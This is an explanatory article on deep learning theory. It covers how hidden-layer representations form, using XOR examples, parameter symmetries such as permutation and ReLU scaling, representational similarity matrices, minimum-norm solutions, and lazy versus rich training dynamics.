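# How internal representations form in neural networks: the role of symmetry and training dynamics

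## What is an internal representation, and what does it mean for one to form?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, each of which produces one number. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input is the network's internal representation of that input.

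These representations form during training, in which an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are good enough. Although nobody writes them by hand, they are often strikingly orderly, and researchers have looked for the reason mainly in symmetry and training dynamics. A symmetry is a change to the network or the task that leaves something important the same. Training dynamics are the path that the connection strengths follow from their starting values to their final ones.

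### A network small enough to write down

A hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds another adjustable number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output $y$:

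$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used XOR in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* to explain why hidden layers matter. A network without hidden layers maps similar inputs to similar outputs, but under XOR the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in both positions and need the same output. They added a hidden neuron that comes on only when both inputs are on, as neuron 2 does here. This neuron changes which patterns are similar to each other, which makes the output easy to compute.

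The weights above are hand-picked. Training has to find such values from examples, starting from an initialization, usually small random numbers. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from their targets; for one example with target $d$, a standard choice is $L=\tfrac12(y-d)^2$. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves all weights a little way against the gradient and repeats:

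$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, which saves computation but makes the steps noisy. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at each step.

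Hidden neurons have no targets of their own, so training changes their weights only because of their effect on the output. Suppose the weights from $x_1$ to the two hidden neurons start at 0.5 and 0.3, the outgoing weights at 0.4 and −0.2, and the biases at zero. For the input (1, 0), the hidden activations are (0.5, 0.3) and the output is 0.14. The target is 1, so the output error is −0.86. By the chain rule, the gradient for a hidden neuron's incoming weight is the output error times the neuron's outgoing weight times the input, which is −0.86 × 0.4 = −0.344 for neuron 1 and +0.172 for neuron 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring bias updates, the two weights become 0.534 and 0.283. This changes the hidden activations for this input, and a representation forms over many such steps.

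The starting weights matter even in this toy case. If the two hidden neurons began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical gradients at every step and remain copies of each other. For this reason, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams started from small random weights "to break symmetry" in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the letter that made this training method widely known.

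### Three ways to describe a representation

For a set of inputs, the representation is a matrix $H$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the XOR network's matrix has the rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

The oldest approach, which comes from neuroscience, looks at one column at a time and asks what makes that neuron respond. Neuron 2 responds only when both inputs are on, so it is natural to describe it as a detector of that feature. (A feature, here and below, is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction responds to. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list a formal definition of the term among the open problems of the field.)

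We can also look along a direction in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Each input is a point in this space, and a weighted sum of its activations measures how far along the direction it lies. The XOR answer is the weighted sum with weights (1, −2). Neither neuron gives the answer alone, because neuron 1 does not separate the cases cleanly and neuron 2 is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 0), whose XOR answers differ.

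The remaining description leaves the axes out and records only how the inputs lie relative to one another. The similarity matrix $HH^\top$ does this by listing the inner product of every pair of rows, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. Here is the full table for the raw inputs $X$ and for the hidden layer $H$:

$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad HH^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\1&1&2\\2&2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

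The raw inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have similarity 0, but their rows in the hidden layer are identical. This is a numerical example of Rumelhart and colleagues' point about XOR.

The responses of the neurons determine the similarity matrix, but different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry and so the same matrix. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) stresses this asymmetry. For example, we can rotate the activation space of the XOR network by sending each point $(a,b)$ to $(0.6a-0.8b,\;0.8a+0.6b)$. The rows become (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, 2.2). The inner products stay the same, and the output weights (2.2, −0.4) now give the right XOR answers. But the network no longer has a detector neuron, because both neurons respond to all three inputs, and neither has an obvious meaning.

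That is a serious worry for anyone who studies single neurons, and Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) partly answer it in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Biological firing rates and ReLU activations cannot be negative, which rules out any rotation that would push an activation below zero. They prove that for a family of problems in which activity must be non-negative and kept small, all optimal solutions contain the same single-neuron responses, provided those responses are "different enough" from one another. This condition matters because the rotation above keeps every number positive, so non-negativity alone would not have preserved the detector.

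The three descriptions differ in what they leave out:

| Change to the hidden layer | Single neurons | Directions | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neurons | Same responses, new labels | Same information, coordinates swapped | Unchanged |
| Rotate all activations | Responses scrambled | Same information along a rotated direction | Unchanged |
| Multiply all activations by $c$ | Same pattern, new scale | Same information, same direction | Every entry multiplied by $c^2$ |
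| Multiply one neuron by $c$ | Same pattern, new scale | Same information along a new direction | Relative sizes change |
| Add a constant to one neuron | Same pattern, shifted | Same information, with an offset | Entries change, distances between inputs do not |

None of these changes affects what a weighted sum can read out, and neither does any other invertible linear change, since the next layer's weights can undo it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) nevertheless argue against treating all representations related by such changes as the same. They prove that a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear change is useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, because it gives the same score to every representation of full rank (one in which no example's row is a linear combination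 of the others). They also point out that training is sensitive to invertible linear changes. In the linear case, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Rotations do not disturb gradient descent in this way, which is a good reason to start from the similarity matrix when studying how representations form.

The geometry of a representation can also have a shape that doesn't appear in any single neuron's activation. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the example of two neurons whose responses to the orientation of an edge follow sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. As the edge turns, the pair of activations traces a circle.

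### Two kinds of symmetry

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some chosen property of an object the same. Turning an equilateral triangle by 120° is a symmetry because the triangle looks the same afterwards. The symmetries that preserve a given property form a group, which is a set of transformations where performing any two in a row gives a member of the set, doing nothing is a member, and every member can be undone by a member. (The formal definition also requires that it makes no difference how one brackets three transformations in a row.) The triangle's group, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses as an illustration, has six members: three rotations, counting the one by 0°, and three reflections. Mathematicians also use the word "representation" for a way of writing the members of a group as matrices, and the term for that here will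 be "group representation".

The literature often uses "symmetry" for both parameter symmetries and data symmetries. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons in the XOR network, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, changes the weights but not the output. A data symmetry is a change to the inputs that leaves the task the same. In XOR, swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't change the correct answer.

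Parameter symmetry comes from the architecture and does not depend on the dataset. It leaves freedom in the weights, because different weights can compute the same function. Data symmetry is a property of the task, regardless of which network is trained on it. It is a source of structure, because a network that treats inputs related by the symmetry in corresponding ways can apply what it has learned about one to the other.

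A symmetry in the data can appear in a hidden layer in more than one form. In the XOR network above, swapping the inputs leaves the hidden activations unchanged. Another network computes XOR from differences: $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and $y=h_1+h_2$. In this network, swapping the inputs swaps the activations of the two hidden neurons. Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 letter describes a network that learned a similar swap when trained to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is its own mirror image. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, each of its two hidden neurons had weights that were equal in size and opposite in sign at mirrored positions in the row, and one neuron's weights were the negative of the other's. Reversing the input therefore swaps the two neurons' weighted sums.

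Zhao and colleagues report a guarantee for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a group of transformations leaves both the training data and the initial first-layer weights unchanged, gradient descent preserves that symmetry at every step. Random initial weights do not normally meet this condition, so any symmetry a network acquires from a random start needs another explanation.

### The puzzle

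The sum-based and difference-based networks both have zero loss on the four XOR inputs. No parameter symmetry connects them, because they compute different outputs for other inputs. For (2, 0), one gives 0 and the other gives 2. Their hidden geometry also differs, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same hidden representation in the sum-based network but representations with similarity 0 in the difference-based network. The loss depends on the hidden layer only through the output, so the loss on these four inputs favors neither solution. As Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in the letter, the desired states of hidden units "are not specified by the task".

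Their experiments showed that something still determines what the hidden neurons represent. They trained a network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each and family trees of identical shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the right relatives. Each person had a separate input neuron, so nothing in the input indicated nationality, age or kinship. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six hidden neurons that received the names mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded the generation, and another the branch of the family. Most of the six did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same representation as the Italian in the same position in the tree. The network also gave the right answers for the four facts it had not seen.

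The correspondence between the trees is a symmetry of the data, and the hidden layer learned to represent it from random starting weights. The test used only four held-out facts, and the interpretation rests on looking at the weights of six neurons. Still, the experiment involves both symmetry and training dynamics. The researchers used weight decay, which removed 0.2% of every weight at each step. They noted that after long training the decay balanced the gradient, so the size of a weight showed how useful it was for reducing the error. The training procedure may therefore determine part of what the task leaves open.

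Simon and colleagues observe that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning but agree that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must move away from their values at initialization. In very wide networks with a certain scaling of the weights, the hidden activations barely move, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Such a network learns its task without forming a representation in any interesting sense. Most of the research is about movement that ends in a recognisable structure. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* that how such structure emerges "has remained a mystery".

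Lack of access is not the obstacle, since a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step of training. What is hard, in Simon and colleagues' view, is the way in which architecture, data, loss and learning rule interact. The regularities that call for an explanation include these:

- Networks often acquire the components of a task one after another, with the strongest first.
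- Late in training, the last hidden layer of a classifier tends to place all examples of a class at nearly the same point and to space the classes evenly, a state known as neural collapse.
- In many layers the activations, the weights and the gradients come to vary along the same directions.
- Networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, encode numbers as waves of particular frequencies.
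- Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle.
- Many concepts correspond to straight directions in activation space.
- Networks with different starting weights, different architectures and even different kinds of data often end up with similar representations, though how similar depends a good deal on the measure.

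## Why can one function have many different internal representations?

The output of a network leaves its hidden layers largely open, because the weights going into a hidden layer and the weights coming out of it can change in ways that cancel. One neuron is enough to show this. In the first XOR network above, neuron 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ and has an outgoing weight of −2. Multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weight by 1/10:

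$$h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1+10x_2-10),\qquad y=h_1-0.2\,h_2$$

For the input (1, 1), the activation of neuron 2 rises from 1 to 10, and the output is 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, as before. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every number $z$, the two networks agree on all possible inputs. The similarity matrix for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) nevertheless changes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\1&1&2\\2&2&5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\1&1&2\\2&2&104\end{pmatrix}$$

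Dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two rows gives the cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. The cosine similarity between the representations of (1, 0) and (1, 1) drops from 0.89 to 0.20. Applying the same change to neuron 1 instead raises it to 0.999. So a network can compute the same function whether its hidden layer represents these two inputs in nearly perpendicular directions or in nearly the same direction.

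### The main parameter symmetries

Write a network with one hidden layer as $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b)$, where the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$. These are the standard symmetries:

| Symmetry | Where it holds | Change to the weights | Effect on the similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | All neurons share one activation function | Reorder the triples $(w_j,b_j,a_j)$ | None |
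| Positive scaling | ReLU | $(w_j,b_j,a_j)\to(\alpha w_j,\alpha b_j,a_j/\alpha)$ with $\alpha>0$ | Multiplies the neuron's contribution by $\alpha^2$ |
| Sign flip | tanh, an S-shaped function with $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$ | $(w_j,b_j,a_j)\to(-w_j,-b_j,-a_j)$ | None |
| Invertible matrix $G$ | No activation function between the layers | $W_1\to GW_1,\;b\to Gb,\;W_2\to W_2G^{-1}$ | $HH^\top\to HG^\top GH^\top$ |

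A symmetry orbit is the set of all weight settings that such changes can turn into one another, and every setting in it computes the same function. Permutations alone put $h!$ settings in the orbit of a layer with $h$ distinct neurons, or about 3.6 million for ten neurons, but they only relabel the neurons. Scaling and invertible matrices matter more here because they stretch the geometry of the representation continuously.

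Linear pairs of layers also occur inside nonlinear networks. Zhao and colleagues give the example of attention, the operation by which a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) decides how much each position in a text should draw on every other position. Attention multiplies the input at one position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, multiplies the input at another by $W_K$ to get a key, and takes the inner product of the two. Only the product $W_QW_K^\top$ affects the result, so the following change leaves every attention score the same:

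$$W_Q\to W_QG^{-1},\qquad W_K\to W_KG^\top$$

The queries and keys themselves can change greatly. Some other symmetries in Zhao and colleagues' catalogue do not change the hidden layer. For example, the softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the outputs, so adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix does not change the probabilities.

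### What each activation function permits

An activation function takes away most of the freedom of a linear layer. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out how much remains. They looked for invertible matrices $A$ that can pass through the activation function, in the sense that some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

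$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for all }z$$

If such a $B$ exists, we can multiply the incoming weights and biases by $A$ and the outgoing weights by $B^{-1}$. This multiplies the hidden activations by $B$ and leaves the output unchanged.

| Activation function | Permitted $A$ | Resulting change $B$ to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix | $A$ |
| Sigmoid | Permutations | $A$ |
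| ReLU | Permutation times positive scaling of each neuron | $A$ |
| Gaussian bump | Permutation times sign flips | The permutation alone |
| Power $x^d$ | Permutation times nonzero scaling of each neuron | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ |

They also proved that for any nonlinear, non-constant activation function that is differentiable except at finitely many points, $A$ must be a permutation times a diagonal matrix (restated in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, 2024). This means $A$ can reorder and rescale the neurons but cannot mix them.

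A rotation by 45° shows why mixing fails for ReLU. It sends the weighted sums (0, −1) to about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU gives (0, 0), and no matrix $B$ can map (0, 0) to (0.71, 0). The next layer can undo a rotation of the activations, as in the XOR example earlier, but a ReLU layer generally cannot produce the rotated activations by rotating its own incoming weights.

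Godfrey and colleagues checked this on small image classifiers with five layers. They transformed the weights just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. Random permutations and positive scalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did.

The only transformations ReLU permits are those that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself. Individual neurons therefore have a special status that they lack in a linear layer, and Godfrey and colleagues suspected this might explain why single neurons are often easier to interpret than random directions. They counted the neurons in large image classifiers that matched a human concept, then rotated the activations and counted again. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, rotation lowered the count. When they removed the ReLU where they had rotated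 the activations and retrained the network, rotation no longer lowered the count. However, the networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching neurons to begin with, so there were fewer matches to lose.

### The same function with different geometry, and the reverse

Linear networks are the case in which the whole set of solutions is known. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks of the form $\hat y=W_2W_1x$ and derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices with the lowest possible training error. (They assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller.) They then separated the solutions by what else the weights minimize, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix:

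| Type of solution | Minimizes, besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert H\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Unique |

The hidden representation can be nearly arbitrary. For example, in a task where the network had to place items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found optimal weights for which the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy.

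Different functions can also share the same internal representation, because changing only the outgoing weights gives a new function and leaves the hidden layer as it was. For example, with the hidden layer of the first XOR network, the output $h_1-h_2$ computes "at least one input is on", and the output $h_2$ computes "both inputs are on". These two functions and XOR therefore have the same similarity matrix.

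This undermines two common ways of comparing networks with each other or with brains. Braun and colleagues let networks wander at random among optimal solutions and compared their hidden layers along the way. The accuracy of a linear regression predicting one hidden layer from another depended mainly on the types of the two solutions, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. The correlation between the layers' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably when either solution was a least-squares solution. It stayed constant between minimum-norm solutions, although a minimum-weight-norm and a minimum-representation-norm solution for the same function did not match perfectly.

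To see why a small norm settles the geometry, take the function that sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(4x_1,x_2)$. One way to compute it is to multiply the inputs by 1 and 10 in the first layer and by 4 and 0.1 in the second. The weaker component then dominates the hidden layer, and the squared weights sum to 117.01. The cheapest way is to split each factor evenly, with 2 and 1 in both layers, for a sum of 10. (The hidden layer can still rotate, but this does not affect the similarity matrix.) In general, a singular value decomposition $W_2W_1=USV^\top$ breaks the minimum-norm function into independent modes. The columns of $V$ are the input directions of the modes, the columns of $U$ are their output directions, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds their strengths. The minimum-weight-norm solutions have the similarity matrix

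$$HH^\top=XVSV^\top X^\top$$

so each mode counts in the hidden layer in proportion to its strength in the function.

Why would a network have a small norm in the first place? Braun and colleagues considered three possible advantages. Accuracy on a second dataset is not one, since it depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and the same goes for robustness to noise in the inputs. Both leave the hidden geometry nearly free. Noise in the weights is different. An error in an outgoing weight does more damage when the activations are large, and an error in an incoming weight does more damage when the outgoing weights are large. For suitably scaled independent noise and $P$ training examples, the expected loss is

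$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert H\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+c\right)$$

where $c$ does not depend on the choice of solution. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimize this, so robustness to weight noise restores a unique similarity matrix.

The proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. They rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also used exact symmetries to expand trained networks, for example by rescaling neurons or adding neurons with no outgoing weight. The expanded networks were exactly as accurate as the originals, but their accuracy fell faster when noise was added to the weights.

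### Three operations on features

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Their starting point is that the similarity matrix is a sum with one term per neuron. If $v_j$ is the column of $H$ that lists the activations of neuron $j$ for all inputs, then

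$$HH^\top=\sum_j v_jv_j^\top$$

They allow the orbit to include networks of different widths, and they prove that all the symmetries they consider act on the hidden layer through three operations and their inverses:

- **Adding a feature.** A new neuron with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the output, but it adds a term $uu^\top$ to the similarity matrix. The same is true of a group of neurons with identical incoming weights and biases whose outgoing weights sum to zero.
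- **Duplicating a feature.** Several copies of a neuron can share its outgoing weight among them. With $n$ copies, the neuron's term counts $n$ times.
- **Scaling a feature.** Scaling a ReLU neuron by $\alpha$ multiplies its term by $\alpha^2$. The sign flip for tanh is scaling by −1.

ReLU also has a less obvious symmetry, which follows from $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. Two neurons with opposite incoming weights and biases can together contribute a straight line to the output, and several such lines can cancel. For example, the tent-shaped function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ stays the same when the incoming weights and biases of all three neurons change sign. Softplus and GELU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, have a similar symmetry. In terms of features, this kind of symmetry again amounts to adding and duplicating.

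Some features are impossible to remove. The output of a ReLU network bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, that is, along the boundary where its weighted sum is zero. Several neurons can share a boundary $q$, and their combined bend is

$$\beta_q=\sum_{j\text{ with boundary }q}\lVert\bar w_j\rVert\,a_j$$

where $\bar w_j$ is the list of incoming weights and bias. In the XOR network, neuron 2 has $\beta=\sqrt3\times(-2)$, and after the scaling by 10 it has $10\sqrt3\times(-0.2)$, which is the same number. Theiss and colleagues prove that two ReLU networks are in the same orbit exactly when they agree on every $\beta_q$ and on the linear part that remains. If $\beta_q$ is not zero, every network in the orbit needs at least one neuron with that boundary, and its feature is essential. All other features are auxiliary. The similarity matrix splits accordingly:

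$$HH^\top=\underbrace{\sum_\ell\gamma_\ell f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\gamma'_k u_ku_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

Here $f_\ell$ and $u_k$ are the essential and auxiliary features. The weights $\gamma_\ell$ and $\gamma'_k$ can be any positive numbers, because scaling can set each one separately. The function therefore determines which boundaries must appear, but not their weights.

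### The XOR networks

To see which solutions training finds, Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR from random starting weights, coding "off" as −1 and "on" as 1. Of these, 296 reached a loss below $10^{-12}$. They fell into six types, which form two families according to the direction in which the boundaries run. The following networks are rescaled versions of one type from each family, with $u=(x_2-x_1)/2$ and $v=(x_1+x_2)/2$:

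$$\text{A: }\;y=4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u+1)+1$$

$$\text{B: }\;y=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v+1)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)-1$$

Both give 1 when exactly one input is on and −1 otherwise. They are different functions, however, since A gives −1 at the point (0, 0) and B gives 1. Now add a third neuron to A that computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v+1)$, a scaled copy of a feature from B, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. These are the similarities for all pairs of inputs:

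| Pair of inputs | A | B | A with the extra neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The columns for A and B have a correlation of −0.03. The expanded network computes exactly the same function as A, yet it has a correlation of only 0.08 with A and 0.99 with B. Theiss and colleagues use the same construction to show that networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, and different functions with similar ones. The misleading similarity to B comes entirely from the auxiliary part of the matrix.

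### How far the geometry can move

Neuroscientists often correlate a network's similarity matrix with one from brain recordings and take a high score as a sign of similar computation. Theiss and colleagues therefore fix the reference matrix and ask which scores networks in a single orbit can attain. For ReLU and other activation functions with the scaling symmetry, they prove that the range of scores grows with each neuron added to the hidden layer until it reaches a limit at some finite width, after which it stays constant.

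The limit depends only on the activation function, the inputs chosen for the comparison and the reference matrix, so networks that compute entirely different functions have the same lowest and highest possible scores. If the reference comes from another network with the same activation function and the same inputs, scores arbitrarily close to 1 are always possible. The extra neuron in network A is an example of this.

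For an arbitrary reference, such as a brain recording, the result needs a rank condition. Add a column of ones to the matrix of $P$ inputs. If the resulting matrix has rank $P$, which means that no input is a weighted average of the others (negative weights included), then every orbit contains networks with scores arbitrarily close to 1 and others with scores arbitrarily close to −1. The required width is at most

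$$N^\star+\frac{P(P-1)}{2}-1$$

where $N^\star$ is the smallest width that can compute the function with these symmetries. For 100 images, this means up to 4,949 additional neurons. The condition normally holds when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, so it is easy to meet with images, which have thousands of pixels.

When it fails, the inputs can rule out some geometries. Suppose the inputs are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and in the reference matrix −1 and 1 are similar to each other but not to 0. A ReLU neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, because its weighted sum at 0 is the average of its weighted sums at −1 and 1. As a result, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can have a positive correlation with this reference, whatever its width.

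### When the smallest weights restore a unique geometry

As in the linear case, the freedom can disappear if the network has the smallest possible weights for its function. Scaling a ReLU neuron leaves the product $\lVert\bar w_j\rVert\lVert a_j\rVert$ fixed, and the sum of squares $\lVert\bar w_j\rVert^2+\lVert a_j\rVert^2$ is then smallest when the two lengths are equal. Auxiliary neurons add to the cost without contributing to the function, so the minimum sets their weights to zero. What remains has a total cost of $2\sum_q\lVert\beta_q\rVert$ and the similarity matrix

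$$HH^\top=\sum_q\lVert\beta_q\rVert\left(t_q\,f_q^+f_q^{+\top}+(1-t_q)\,f_q^-f_q^{-\top}\right)$$

Here $f_q^+$ and $f_q^-$ are the activations of two neurons that share the boundary $q$, face opposite ways, and have incoming weights of length 1. The first neuron's share is $t_q$. Each boundary now counts in proportion to how sharply the function bends there.

For the XOR network at the start of this section, the squared weights and biases sum to 10. The scaling by 10 raises this sum to 303.04, and the minimum for the orbit is about 9.76. At the minimum, the cosine similarity between the representations of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.84, and widening the network does not change this similarity.

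This result requires that the essential neurons can reproduce the linear part of the function without auxiliary neurons, and that the shares $t_q$ have only one possible value. For ReLU, the second condition holds if the matrices $\beta_q\bar w_q^\top$ (with $\bar w_q$ scaled to length 1) are linearly independent. All six types of XOR solution meet both conditions.

The tent function violates the second. Its three neurons can all face right or all face left, and both arrangements are optimal, but their similarity matrices differ if the inputs include a number above 1. With six or more neurons, the network can also mix the two arrangements in any proportion, which gives a continuous family of optimal geometries.

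Minimizing the activations instead of the incoming weights can also fail, because a minimum may not exist. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ outputs zero on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Its incoming weights can grow without changing these activations while its outgoing weight shrinks toward zero, so there is no minimum. Whether training ends at or near a minimum-norm point depends on weight decay and the noise in SGD.

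### How much of the real variation these symmetries cover

Theiss and colleagues' theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and a specific list of symmetries, and they do not claim that this list yields every network that computes a given function. Earlier work had shown that such a list is complete for some activation functions and input distributions when one network learns to imitate another, but no such proof exists for all the activation functions they treat. Deeper networks can compute the same function in additional ways, because a change in one layer can compensate for a change in another. One function may therefore have a wider range of geometries than the theorems cover.

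Two networks that both solve a task also need not be in the same orbit. Godfrey and colleagues tested how far the permitted transformations can explain the differences between separately trained networks. In 32 pairs of image classifiers with different random starts and an accuracy of about 91%, they connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a small adapter. With an arbitrary linear adapter (plus an offset), the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. They also tried an adapter that could only permute and rescale the channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. With this adapter, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all but one of the layers.

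Permutation and scaling thus account for much, but not all, of the difference. The remaining difference is consistent with earlier findings that one trained network's neurons are not simply a reordering of another's.

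## When do new features form, and why one after another?

Training reshapes a hidden layer only if the network cannot reach its targets through tiny changes to its starting weights. The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no activation function. For an input of 1, the hidden activation equals the incoming weight $w$, and the output is $aw$, where $a$ is the outgoing weight. If the target is 1, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps) changes the weights according to

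$$\tau\frac{dw}{dt}=a(1-aw),\qquad \tau\frac{da}{dt}=w(1-aw)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. These equations keep $a^2-w^2$ constant, so we can work out where training ends for different starting weights:

| Start | End | $a^2+w^2$, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0.1,\;a=0.1$ | $w=1,\;a=1$ | 0.02 and 2 |
| $w=10,\;a=0$ | $w\approx10.0005,\;a\approx0.1$ | 100 and 100.02 |
| $w=0,\;a=10$ | $w\approx0.1,\;a\approx10.0005$ | 100 and 100.02 |

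The last column matters because it sets the learning speed. The output $u=aw$ obeys $\tau\,du/dt=(a^2+w^2)(1-u)$. In a general network $f$ with weights $\theta$, the neural tangent kernel plays the same role:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a training step on the input $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In the lazy regime, the kernel hardly changes during training, and the network learns like a linear model with fixed features. With $w=10$ at the start, the hidden activation changes by 0.005% while the output goes from 0 to 1. In the rich regime, the kernel changes together with the weights. When the weights start at 0.1, the kernel grows a hundredfold and the hidden activation tenfold.

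Starting from $w=0$ is a mixed case. The kernel stays nearly constant, but the hidden activation grows from 0 to 0.1, so a small feature forms.

### Scale and width

Theorists studied lazy training mostly in very wide networks, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that its main cause is scale rather than width. If we multiply a network's output by a large number $\alpha$, weight changes of about $1/\alpha$ are enough to move the output by a given amount, and the gradients barely change over such a short distance. Essentially any model with adjustable parameters becomes lazy this way if its output starts close to zero. Large initial weights have a similar effect. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer is lazy when its random initial weights have a large variance.

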